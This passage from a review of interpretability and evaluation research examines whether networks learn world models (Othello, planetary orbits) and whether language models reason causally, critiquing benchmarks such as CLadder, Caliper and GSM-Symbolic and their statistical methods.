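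A perfect learner would also average only 0.5 on the second measure, because two states get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. If we count coin-flipping as 0 on the first measure and constant output as 0 on the second, the example scores become 0.5 and 1.

Both measures are necessary. A network that always outputs 1 gets a perfect score for respecting state but 0 for distinguishing it, and one that flips a coin for each input gets the reverse scores.

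### Results for lattices and Othello

In the lattice task, an agent makes a sequence of moves along a line with up to five positions. The table gives rescaled scores for the five-position version and for Othello. LSTM and Mamba-2 are networks that read a sequence step by step and carry a summary forward. "Untrained" networks started fine-tuning from random weights.

| Network | Lattice: respecting | Lattice: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
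|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All the trained networks predicted legal moves more than 99% of the time. Their lattice scores were high when the line had few positions but fell on longer lines. The high scores show that the method can give a network a good result. In Othello, the trained transformer scored no better than the untrained one on respecting the board and worse on distinguishing boards.

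Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and a network that only has to predict legal moves can do so without telling them apart. The results supported this: the trained transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when they allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they did not, and all five types of network showed a gap in the same direction. They also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same moves as the true board.

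But the trained networks had learned something reusable about the board. Transformers fine-tuned to predict which colour had more discs were 96% accurate with earlier training on Othello and 75% accurate without it. This fits badly with the transformer's scores on the two measures, which were no better after training.

The paper reports that networks with better scores on its measures transfer better to such tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. However, it omits the signs of these correlations, and recalculating them from its published scores gives the same values for accuracy, but negative. The problem comes from how the paper combines its two measures. It divides the score for respecting state by one minus the score for distinguishing state, and this ratio becomes very large when outputs are close to random. An untrained simple recurrent network that was among the worst at transfer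 scored 0.23 for respecting state and 0.99 for distinguishing state, a ratio of about 23. The other nine networks had ratios between 1.4 and 4.5. The data therefore do not support the claim that the combined score predicts which networks will transfer well.

### Orbits without gravity

The same paper applies the method to planets. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

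F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation.

They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a solar system with one star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. The model's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in systems outside its training data. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position.

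The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones. It also did badly when they fine-tuned it on 1% of the force vectors in our solar system and tested it on the rest.

In a larger experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five random samples of its predictions. Each sample gave a different formula, and none was Newton's law. One was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and another was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. They also tested a simple method that was given the true masses,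 positions and velocities and predicted each force from the most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave Newton's law in all five samples.

The search found a different formula for each sample, which suggests that no short formula of this kind fits the network's predictions. A single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the samples were random draws from the same population, so if one formula had described the predictions well, the search should have found something similar each time. Vafa and colleagues read too much into the formulas when they conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

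The team also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten force values from each of five solar systems and had them predict the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor, but the team hadn't told the models that the numbers were forces. The test was small, and much stronger models have since replaced these 2025 ones.

### What fine-tuning can hide or add

Fine-tuning changes the network, so a poor result may reflect how the network adapts rather than what it represented beforehand. The comparison method in the orbit experiment succeeded, but it was given the true state as input and was not a fine-tuned transformer. Its success therefore doesn't show that a transformer with the right internal state would also succeed after fine-tuning.

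Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment to test this objection. They left the trained network unchanged and fitted a weighted sum of its internal activity to the force. On 50 new test sets, this sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The same method applied to the planets' positions reached only 0.45, so the network had computed something much closer to force than its inputs. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the true force.

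The researchers traced the damage to the network's deeper layers, where fine-tuning had weakened the information about speed and distance but left the information about mass intact. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This could explain the poor force vectors for our own solar system, but not the strange formulas in the larger experiment, where Vafa and colleagues drew the stars' masses from a wide range.

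In another of the team's experiments, fine-tuning made a network look better than it was. The team had trained networks to predict simulated supernova explosions, but none predicted them well, so a weighted sum of the internal activity failed to recover the energy of the gas, with an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, presumably because the network learned about energy during fine-tuning. Neither a good nor a bad score after fine-tuning therefore proves whether the original network had the right model.

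The two orbit results are compatible, since Internò and colleagues found that information about force was present in the network, while Vafa and colleagues found that fine-tuning did not make good use of it. An organised causal representation must be reused across tasks, so the second finding is evidence against one, but weaker evidence than if fine-tuning had left the original representation intact. The first finding does not show that the network uses force to predict orbits. To show that, somebody would have to edit the network's representation of force and check that the predicted orbit changes accordingly, as Li and colleagues did in a similar test with the Othello board.

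### Kepler's model and Newton's

The probe also depends on the world model the researcher chooses to test. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters especially for orbits because Kepler's ellipses predict them without using forces.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) first looked for a simpler reason why the original network might have missed Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so at the start of training, neighbouring positions were as unrelated as distant ones. In the trained network, a weighted sum of a bin's internal code explained only 86% of the variation in its true position. The inverse-square law needs accurate distances, which are hard to compute from such a rough map.

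Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on exact coordinates, in a simpler world with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. They added noise to the past positions during training so that the networks would learn to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could use.

With 100 past positions, probes explained 99.8% of the variation in the shape of the ellipse but only about 90% of the variation in the force. With two past positions, they explained about 90% for the ellipse and 99.9% for the force.

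The reason is easy to see from the equations of motion. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A network with only two positions has to add the acceleration, which in this world is the force per unit of the planet's mass. A network with 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Fitting an ellipse also averages out errors in individual positions, and the networks with longer histories predicted better. So Newton's model was not the best one for the task the networks were trained on.

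A network with a poor Newtonian score may still have a world model. For a single undisturbed planet, an ellipse and a position along it can determine the future motion as well as a position and a velocity can. But Vafa and colleagues used labels that were linear functions of the Newtonian quantities, and these labels may be complicated functions of the ellipse. They could therefore be hard to learn for a network that had learned Kepler's model, even if it tracked the planet perfectly.

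The two models make different predictions after something disturbs the planet. Suppose a collision speeds up a planet in a circular orbit by a little over 41% without changing its direction. The planet will then escape the sun. A network that computes the force from the last two positions can predict the new path as soon as it has two positions from after the collision. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions will make predictions biased towards the old circle until enough new positions have replaced the old ones. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would be better at predicting motion unlike its training data. A simulated collision would test this directly.

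## Rewording causal questions while keeping their structure

A language model may answer that smoking raises the risk of cancer because it learned this from its training text, without using any of the numbers in the question. Researchers check for this with structure-preserving perturbations, which change the words of a causal question but keep its causal relations and numbers.

### Questions written from a causal model

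Zhijing Jin and colleagues released the benchmark CLadder in 2023, and Xun used it on small transformers. It suits such a test because a program writes each question from a structural causal model. The program picks a causal graph, some probabilities and one of ten question types from Pearl's three levels. It then computes the yes-or-no answer and turns everything into English with a template.

One question concerns a drug. Among patients not assigned the drug, 18% take it and 30% have freckles. Among patients assigned it, 59% take it and 29% have freckles. Does taking the drug increase the chance of freckles? Patients who choose to take a drug may differ from the rest in ways nobody observed, so we can't simply compare the two groups. But suppose that nothing unobserved influences the assignment, and that assignment affects freckles only by changing who takes the drug. The effect of taking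 it is then the difference in freckles divided by the difference in drug-taking:

(0.29 − 0.30) / (0.59 − 0.18) ≈ −0.02

The answer is therefore no. With a different causal graph, the same four numbers could require a different calculation.

Vamosi explains in *CRAwDAD* (2025) that CLadder questions come in three vocabularies. Ordinary questions use familiar variables. Anti-commonsense questions replace a familiar variable with an unrelated one, so that ear shape might affect tar deposits in the lungs. Nonsense questions give every variable an invented name, so that "zory" might affect "gwet".

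### Replacing names with symbols

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced each variable name in ordinary CLadder questions with a symbol, so "smoking" became X1 and "cancer" became X2. Their program numbers the variables in order of appearance and also replaces plurals. It replaces the longest names first so that it treats "tar deposit" as one variable. It leaves numbers, probability terms and words such as "increase" unchanged.

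Call the original question q and the renamed one T(q). For any reasoner R that uses only the causal model and the query,

R(T(q)) = R(q)

A model whose answers change when a causal question is reworded is, almost by definition, sensitive to the wording, since both versions have the same graph, probabilities and right answer. This doesn't show that the model can't reason causally. It might reason well about variables it recognises but lose track of symbols, and people's reasoning also depends on content.

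Yu and Zhou tested fourteen models with publicly available weights. Five had between 3.8 and 14 billion parameters, and nine had between 70 billion and about a trillion. The table gives the average accuracy of the five smaller models on 500 questions per level.

| Level | Original wording | Symbols | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| Intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% | 7.6 |
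| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% | 2.7 |

The nine larger models fell 6.7 points on the interventional questions, from 64.2% to 57.5%. When the researchers applied the same renaming to questions that already used nonsense words, the smaller models' average loss was almost exactly zero.

Yu and Zhou conclude that these models show little evidence of causal reasoning once the familiar words are gone. Citing the two zeros, they argue that if symbols simply made questions harder, performance on the association questions should have dropped too, and that the nonsense questions show the loss comes from removing meaningful names.

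### Scores with no room to fall

Neither zero is strong evidence. The smaller models scored 50.8% on the association questions in their original wording, about what guessing would give. Because of this floor effect, rewording the questions with symbols could have made every question harder without lowering that score.

The nonsense questions have the same problem. Three of the five models scored near chance on them before renaming. Of the other two, Qwen2.5-7B answered no to every interventional question, and Mistral-7B answered yes to 92% of them. The low scores fit the idea that these small models need familiar words, but the lack of a further drop after renaming isn't additional evidence for it.

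Floor effects also distort comparisons between scores that did fall. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, so the interventional score of 61.8% was only 11.8 points above chance. Its 7.6-point drop erased about 64% of that margin. The counterfactual score fell by 2.7 points, and Yu and Zhou offer an explanation for this smaller drop based on how CLadder words those questions. But that score started only 6.0 points above chance, so it lost about 45% of its margin.

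The larger models lost 6.7 of their 14.2 points of usable signal, about 47%. Because the larger and smaller models lost a similar number of points, Yu and Zhou infer that making models bigger does not close the gap. As a share of usable signal, however, the larger models lost somewhat less than the smaller ones, whose losses ranged from 42% for Phi-3-mini to 86% for Mistral-7B. These percentages are rough, because a small denominator magnifies noise in the scores.

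### Answers without working

The larger models had to answer in a single token (a word or part of a word), so they could not write out any reasoning. The freckles question takes two subtractions and a division, which few people would attempt without paper.

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and tested OpenAI models on them with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 76% to 92%, and that of GPT-5.5 from 81% to 95%. One-token scores therefore fall well short of what such models can do. Yu and Zhou do restrict their claim to models that answer without examples or further training.

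They also tested DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning. It lost 3.2 points on CLadder, about half the average loss for the larger models, although around a fifth of its outputs contained no readable answer. They gave the smaller models a prompt that asks for four steps of causal analysis. Accuracy on the original questions was 31%, but almost half of the outputs had no readable answer and were counted as wrong. Roughly 60% of the readable answers were right. The researchers had capped the outputs at 256 tokens, so many may have ended before the model reached its answer.

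After seeing five solved examples, Qwen2.5-14B got 72% of the renamed interventional questions right, while it got 64% of the original ones right without any examples. So this model could handle symbols under some conditions.

A model can also learn a shortcut from solved examples. In an Alignment Forum post about GPT-3, Hobbhahn and Lieberum told the model that a blue ball hits a red ball, which hits a green ball, and asked which ball started the chain. They also tried nonsense words and reordered the sentences. When the solved examples had one order and the question had another, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell by about 20 points on average across their tasks, though they ran no statistical tests. The model seems to have copied the position of the answer from the examples.

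### Renaming that damages the question

The invariance claim also requires the renamed question to pose the same problem as the original, and some of the questions that Yu and Zhou print do not. In the renamed freckles question, X3 stands for freckles in the figures, but the final sentence is about the chance of X2, which stood for "treatment". In another, the figures are for people who "drink coffee" while the final sentence is about "X2 coffee", because the program replaced "drinking" but not "drink". The reader has to guess that X2 means drinking.

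Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some phrases become slightly ungrammatical. They argue that grammar can't be the main cause of the losses, because the losses are concentrated in certain question types and stories. But broken references could also be more common in some stories. Yu and Zhou think the losses were largest where people have strong beliefs about causes, as with vaccines and obesity, but the five worst-affected topics also included candles and penguins.

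None of the three printed questions states its causal graph. If the models received them in this form, the original words were the only clue to the graph. "Assigned" and "taking" suggest a drug trial, in which assignment comes first and affects health only through the drug. Replacing such words removes causal information, so even a perfect reasoner might answer differently.

### When the nouns hold the knowledge

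This problem is much worse on the other two benchmarks, CRASS and e-CARE. CRASS has 274 questions about what would have happened in everyday situations, with four options each. e-CARE has questions about everyday causes and effects, with two options each. *Compressed Causal Reasoning* (2025) points out that CRASS has no explicit causal graphs or variables. Yu and Zhou therefore replaced every noun in both benchmarks. The larger models' scores fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE.

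In a CRASS-style question, a man drops a glass on a stone floor, and the reader must say what would have happened if he had dropped a pillow. After the renaming, X1 drops X2 on X3, and the reader must say what would have happened if X1 had dropped X4. Nobody can answer this, because the causal model has to come from the reader's knowledge of glass and pillows, whereas a CLadder question is supposed to supply its own. The equation R(T(q)) = R(q) no longer holds, and we would expect a large loss in accuracy from a model that reasons well about objects it can identify.

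Yu and Zhou found that answers changed from right to wrong more often when more of a question's nouns were replaced. On e-CARE the rate rose from 21% with up to two nouns replaced to 37% with eight or more. They interpret this as evidence that models rely on familiar words, but we would equally expect it if replacing nouns removed knowledge needed to answer the question. The CLadder results are therefore the only ones in *Caliper* that bear on causal reasoning, and damaged questions may have inflated those by an unknown amount.

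### Separating an effect from noise

Yu and Zhou report p ≈ 0.031 for the 7.6-point loss, using a sign test, which counts only how many models did worse after the renaming. If renaming had no effect, each model would be equally likely to do better or worse, and all five would do worse with probability (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.031. This is the lowest p-value the test can give with five models, and it would be the same whether each model lost one point or thirty.

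Across the three benchmarks, 39 of 40 model-benchmark combinations showed a loss, and the paper gives p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for this result. The calculation treats the 40 results as independent, but the models answered the same questions, and three of them are successive versions of DeepSeek-V3.

Each model answered every question in both wordings, so a better test would count how many answers changed in each direction. A loss of 7.6 points is 38 questions out of 500. If 60 answers changed from right to wrong and 22 from wrong to right, the split is 4.2 standard deviations from the even split expected if renaming had no systematic effect. If 200 changed from right to wrong and 162 from wrong to right, the loss is still 38 questions, but the split is only 2.0 standard deviations from even. In that second case, renaming mainly scrambled the answers, which comparing the two averages would not reveal.

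Questions about the same story are not independent either. The average result ranged from a loss of 21 points on vaccine questions to a gain of 9 points on water questions. Resampling whole stories would estimate how much the result would vary with new material. The confidence interval in *Caliper*, 6.4 to 8.8 points, reflects only the variation among five models.

Another kind of noise comes from the models themselves. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change even when the question does not. Yu and Zhou avoided this on the smaller models by always taking the most probable token. For tests that allow random choices, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, propose this procedure:

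1. Collect several responses to the original prompt and equally many to the altered one.
2. Convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar the original responses are to one another.
3. Measure how similar the original responses are to the altered ones, and calculate how far this second set of similarities differs from the first.
4. Pool all the responses, divide them at random into two groups and repeat the comparison many times. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

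For yes-or-no questions, we can count answers instead of measuring similarities. Suppose a model says yes in 18 of 20 runs with the original wording and in 12 of 20 with symbols. If we shuffle the 40 answers into two groups of 20, the groups differ by at least this much about 6% of the time, so 20 runs per wording are too few to establish even a 30-point change on a single question.

Rauba and colleagues applied their method to paraphrased questions and found significant changes in 5% of cases for GPT-3.5, 15% for GPT-4 and up to 45% for weaker models. They counted a change as significant at p < 0.05, so a model unaffected by the paraphrasing would also show significant changes in about 5% of cases. GPT-3.5 therefore showed no detectable sensitivity to it.

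This method measures whether the responses changed, not whether they were right. Its results also depend on how meaning is represented. A later version, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), assumes that responses people judge equally similar are equally close in the numerical representation. "The drug raises the risk" and "the drug lowers the risk" differ by only one word, and a representation that put them close together would hide the difference that matters most in a causal test.

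### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

An earlier dispute about school mathematics shows how much these controls can matter. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 word problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates. They made 50 new versions of each by changing names and numbers, and tested 25 models. The steps needed to solve each problem stayed the same, but most models did worse on the new versions. Gemma2-9B, for example, fell from 87% to 79%. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. The researchers suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solutions from their training data.

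Mirzadeh and colleagues tested significance by comparing the 50 scores on new versions with the single score on the original problems. This treats the original score as exact, although it comes from only 100 problems and could easily be off by several points. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that the test should allow for uncertainty in both the original and new scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues defended their assumptions but conceded that the results would not be significant under Ivanova's.

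Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models. They used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = average level + difficulty of the template + effect of being a new version

The analysis compares each problem with its own variants, so an unusually easy or hard template no longer distorts the result. It estimates uncertainty by resampling whole templates 2,000 times. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change.

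They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers. For each problem, they added up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, so that 44 and 58 together count as about 3.4. Once they controlled for this total, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. One of the eight, Phi-2, also showed no significant effect when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, so its difficulty seems to have been with calculation.

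With only 100 original problems, the design could miss a real loss of a few points, so a non-significant result does not show that the effect is zero. The re-analysis shows that the evidence was too weak for a general claim about language models, and that changing the numbers in a problem can make it harder without changing its structure.

Two early reasoning models from OpenAI lost little or no accuracy in the original experiment. o1-mini scored 93% on the original problems and 94.5% on the new versions, while o1-preview fell from 96% to 92.7%. After the researchers added two further conditions to each problem, o1-preview still scored 94%.

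Both o1-mini and o1-preview did worse when Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant detail to a problem. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count toward the total, but o1-mini subtracted them. On problems with an added detail, o1-mini scored 66% and o1-preview scored 77%, compared with 18% for the much smaller Phi-3-mini. Some of the added details are less clearly irrelevant. One problem compares the cost of bread and muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably suppose that the donation matters. The right answer is then open to dispute, and the perturbation may not have preserved the problem's structure.

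### Two kinds of recitation

Yu and Zhou present their work as a test of the claim by Zečević and colleagues that language models are "causal parrots" that recite causal facts from their training text. If a model gets its CLadder answers from such facts, it should do worse on questions with nonsense words, which match no facts, and worse still on anti-commonsense questions, where the facts are misleading. The table combines results from Vamosi and from Clarke and colleagues. Vamosi took the GPT-4 figures from the original CLadder paper.

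| Model | Ordinary words | Nonsense words | Anti-commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step prompt | 69% | 72% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion version | 78% | 77% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94% | 94% | 95% |

The vocabulary makes almost no difference. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 had about as much signal as Yu and Zhou's smaller models, and losing 64% of it would have lowered its score by about 8 points. Each column has different questions, so the comparison is less exact than a paired one, but an effect of that size would be hard to miss. Reciting facts about smoking or vaccines can't explain these scores. The parrot claim may fit the smaller models in *Caliper* when they answer in one token, but this version of it fails for stronger models that reason in writing.

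A model might instead have learned the usual patterns in CLadder questions. Many questions about average effects give two probabilities near the start, and comparing them gives the answer. Another type is about whether talent affects hard work, given a correlation between the two among students at elite institutions. The right answer is always yes if the question contains "not" and always no otherwise. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on surface features such as the first, second and last probabilities and the presence of certain phrases. It got 87% of the questions right.

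Renaming the variables would leave nearly all of these features unchanged, so the forest would score almost perfectly on the *Caliper* test even though nothing in it represents a cause or an effect. Stable answers under renaming are therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning.

Clarke and colleagues think current models probably do much the same as the forest, because CLadder has been public since 2023 and may be in their training data. When they deleted the background and the causal graph from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance when the researchers deleted probabilities needed for the calculation. On one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy over repeated runs from 100% to about 0%.

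Surface patterns clearly contribute to the scores, but Clarke's own results suggest that they don't fully explain them. On counterfactual questions with deterministic rules, the forest scored 49%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94%. On questions about the effect of a treatment on those who received it, the forest scored 99% and GPT-5.5 only 89%. If GPT-5.5 were using the same patterns as the forest, we would expect it to do well and badly on the same types of question as the forest. These comparisons can't rule out subtler patterns that a stronger learner might have found.

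Deleting the graph is also less damaging than it sounds, because a model could reconstruct it from the rest of the question. When a question lists freckles and drug-taking separately for each assignment, an experienced reader can almost tell from that which method to use.

As further evidence, Clarke and colleagues report that leading models scored 49–52% on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions, while the forest trained on CLadder scored 79%. But the leading models' scores are odd, because a model that scored 94% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals did no better than chance on a similar task, and every GPT model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 did equally badly. Somebody should check the scoring before relying on this result.

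None of the forest's features record the direction of the arrows in the causal graph. This limitation would show up on a question that keeps the same figures and phrases but reverses one arrow, changing the right answer.

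## Changing the causal rule and checking whether answers follow

When a tester reverses one arrow in a causal graph, a system with a causal model should change its answer to match. If it doesn't, the system may not have incorporated the change, or it may have done so but worked out the consequences incorrectly.

### Accepting a premise and working out what follows

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the two steps with the question of whether 6 would be divisible by 2 if 6 were prime. A model has to treat 6 as prime and then infer that 2 does not divide it. The example makes the distinction clear but would be a poor test item. No change to the world could make 6 prime, so it is unclear which other facts of arithmetic should still hold, and someone could reasonably answer yes.

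Causal premises are easier to score. Suppose we tell a model about the backwards barometer, whose needle goes up when the pressure goes down, and ask two questions:

1. The pressure is low. Is the needle probably high or low?
2. The needle is low. Is a storm more or less likely than usual?

The first answer, "high", only restates the premise. The second, "less likely", requires an inference, because a low needle now indicates high pressure. A model that answers "low" and "more likely" has kept the original rule and reasoned correctly from it. A model that answers "high" and "more likely" has accepted the premise but failed to infer its consequence. If a model gets the first question right on 90 of 100 such items, and the second right on 54 of those 90, it scores 90% for accepting premises and 60% for deriving consequences. Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so nearly all of this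 model's difficulty is with inference.

### Familiar tasks under altered rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built an early version of this check. They altered a rule in each of 11 tasks that language models often did well. For example, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 had to add numbers in base 9, run programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and judge whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places.

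Base 9 has no digit 9, so 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. When prompted to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. To check that it understood the rule, the researchers asked it for the next whole number after a given one in base 9, and it got 90% right. Misunderstanding the rule therefore seems to explain only a small part of the drop. The chess result is even clearer, because GPT-4 always gave the right starting squares for the swapped pieces, but its judgments of the openings were only 53.6% accurate, compared with 87.8% in ordinary chess. Guessing would give 50%.

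Altered tasks can also be harder in themselves. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and GPT-4 had no practice. After 16 worked examples, its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, so the first score greatly understated what it could do. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist in one model. Most of the rules they tested, such as the number base, are not causal.

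### Resisting a premise and copying it

Strong causal knowledge may keep a model from following a false premise. *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B on short stories, some of which contradict common sense. In one story, a stressful job causes a lack of sleep, which makes a woman happier, so within the story the job leads to happiness. GPT-4o usually answered such questions correctly when the story agreed with common knowledge and did poorly when it didn't. Neither worked examples nor step-by-step prompts solved the problem.

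Yet GPT-4o could usually write out the causal graph of the same stories. When the researchers took the answers directly from its graph, accuracy was about as high as for stories that agree with common sense. Most of this benefit disappeared when they gave the graph back to the model together with the story. The model had extracted the premises correctly but did not use them, so a test that only checked whether it accepted the premises would have missed the problem.

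The opposite error is to follow a premise by copying its wording. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) tested five early models with sentences such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them" and compared two completions of the next sentence, in which families would feed cats either fish or cabbages. GPT-3 preferred the completion that fitted the premise in 71% of computer-generated items. But a model could choose "cabbages" only because the word often appears near "vegetarians".

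The researchers therefore wrote a version in which the second sentence begins "In reality", so that fish is right again. RoBERTa, a smaller model, preferred the cabbage-type answer in 61% of items before this change and 57% after it, so it was mostly responding to the word. GPT-3's rate fell from 71% to 28%, but only from 69% to 56% on a small set of hand-written items.

Using both versions separates the errors. A model that resists the premise answers "fish" both times, and one that copies answers "cabbages" both times. Only a model that distinguishes the imagined world from the real one answers "cabbages" and then "fish". If the test used only the first version, the copying model's answers would all be marked correct.

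Strong prior knowledge doesn't always make a model resist a false premise. In all five models, the more strongly a model preferred the true answer without any premise, the more strongly it tended to prefer the false one with the premise. The three researchers suggest that facts common in ordinary text may also be common in hypothetical text. Their premises also began with "if", whereas Yamin's stories presented strange causal links as fact. Presenting the links that way may make it easier for a model to rely on its prior knowledge instead.

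### Open-ended questions about altered worlds

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents WhatIfBench, a benchmark of 220 questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. The questions have no single right answer, so the benchmark scores the explanation. Another model, GPT-5.4, breaks each answer into claims and the causal links between them. Half of the score is the share of links that the text explicitly supports. The other half depends on how well the answer meets a list of requirements for the question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms.

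GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, with 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. The other four, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Max and GLM-5.1, scored between 52 and 56. The researchers then labelled the errors in answers that scored below 60. An answer could have several labels.

| Error | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Premise drift: the answer departs from the altered premise | 14.5% | 30.3% |
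| Causal gap: a link is unsupported or a step is missing | 49.3% | 60.6% |
| Topology fragmentation: a long causal chain breaks up | 42.0% | 41.3% |
| Mechanism missing: too little detail about how the effect comes about | 18.8% | 34.9% |
| Rubric misalignment: the answer misses requirements specific to the question | 15.9% | 27.5% |

Premise drift means that a model fails to keep to the premise, while causal gaps, broken chains and missing mechanisms mean that it fails to derive the premise's consequences. For both models, causal gaps were at least twice as common as premise drift. The rates cover only weak answers, so they don't measure how often a model makes each error overall.

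The label "causal gap" also partly reflects how a model writes. Links only have to be explicit in the text, so an answer can lose marks for leaving out an obvious step or gain them for clearly stating a false mechanism. Human checkers judged about one in ten of the extracted links invalid, which adds some error. The final scores still correlated fairly well with human ratings, at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human raters.

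### Three questions about one passage

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five-option multiple-choice questions, which are easier to mark. Each of its 4,145 passages comes with one question about a cause stated in the passage, one about the effect of a new action, and one about what would have happened if a past event had been different. The table gives results for prompts without worked examples. The two Qwen rows show versions of one model, with and without training to reason at length before answering.

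| | Stated cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 90.4% | 77.5% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-Next, standard | 89.6% | 75.1% | 64.5% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

Reasoning training changed scores by less than a point on stated causes but by 6 points on counterfactuals. Comparing the two Qwen models gives better evidence for this than comparing models from different companies, because those models differ in many other ways. People scored only about 5 points lower in the last column than in the first, so the counterfactual questions were not much harder for them.

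The study may somewhat overstate the gap between models and people, because the researchers kept only pairs of events that three models, including GPT-5, classified as causally unrelated without the passage. This kept models from answering from memory, but it also selected links that GPT-5 in particular was unlikely to predict. The researchers did not similarly filter out links that people would expect.

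Each wrong option belongs to a fixed category, so a model's errors show how it fails. Gemini 3 Flash made 424 errors on stated causes and 1,395 on counterfactuals. Choices of a true but irrelevant fact rose only from about 190 to 230. Choices that contradicted the passage or the question's premise rose from about 50 to 370, and choices with no basis in the passage rose from about 120 to 700. So the model had trouble with both steps, but more often it seems to have supplied consequences that the text didn't support.

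### Changing a premise and changing it back

Writing correct answers for altered worlds is slow work. Lin and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need them, called double counterfactual consistency. A model answers a question, changes a premise and answers again, and then reverses the change and answers a third time. It passes if the first and third answers agree:

answer to the original question = answer after the change and its reversal

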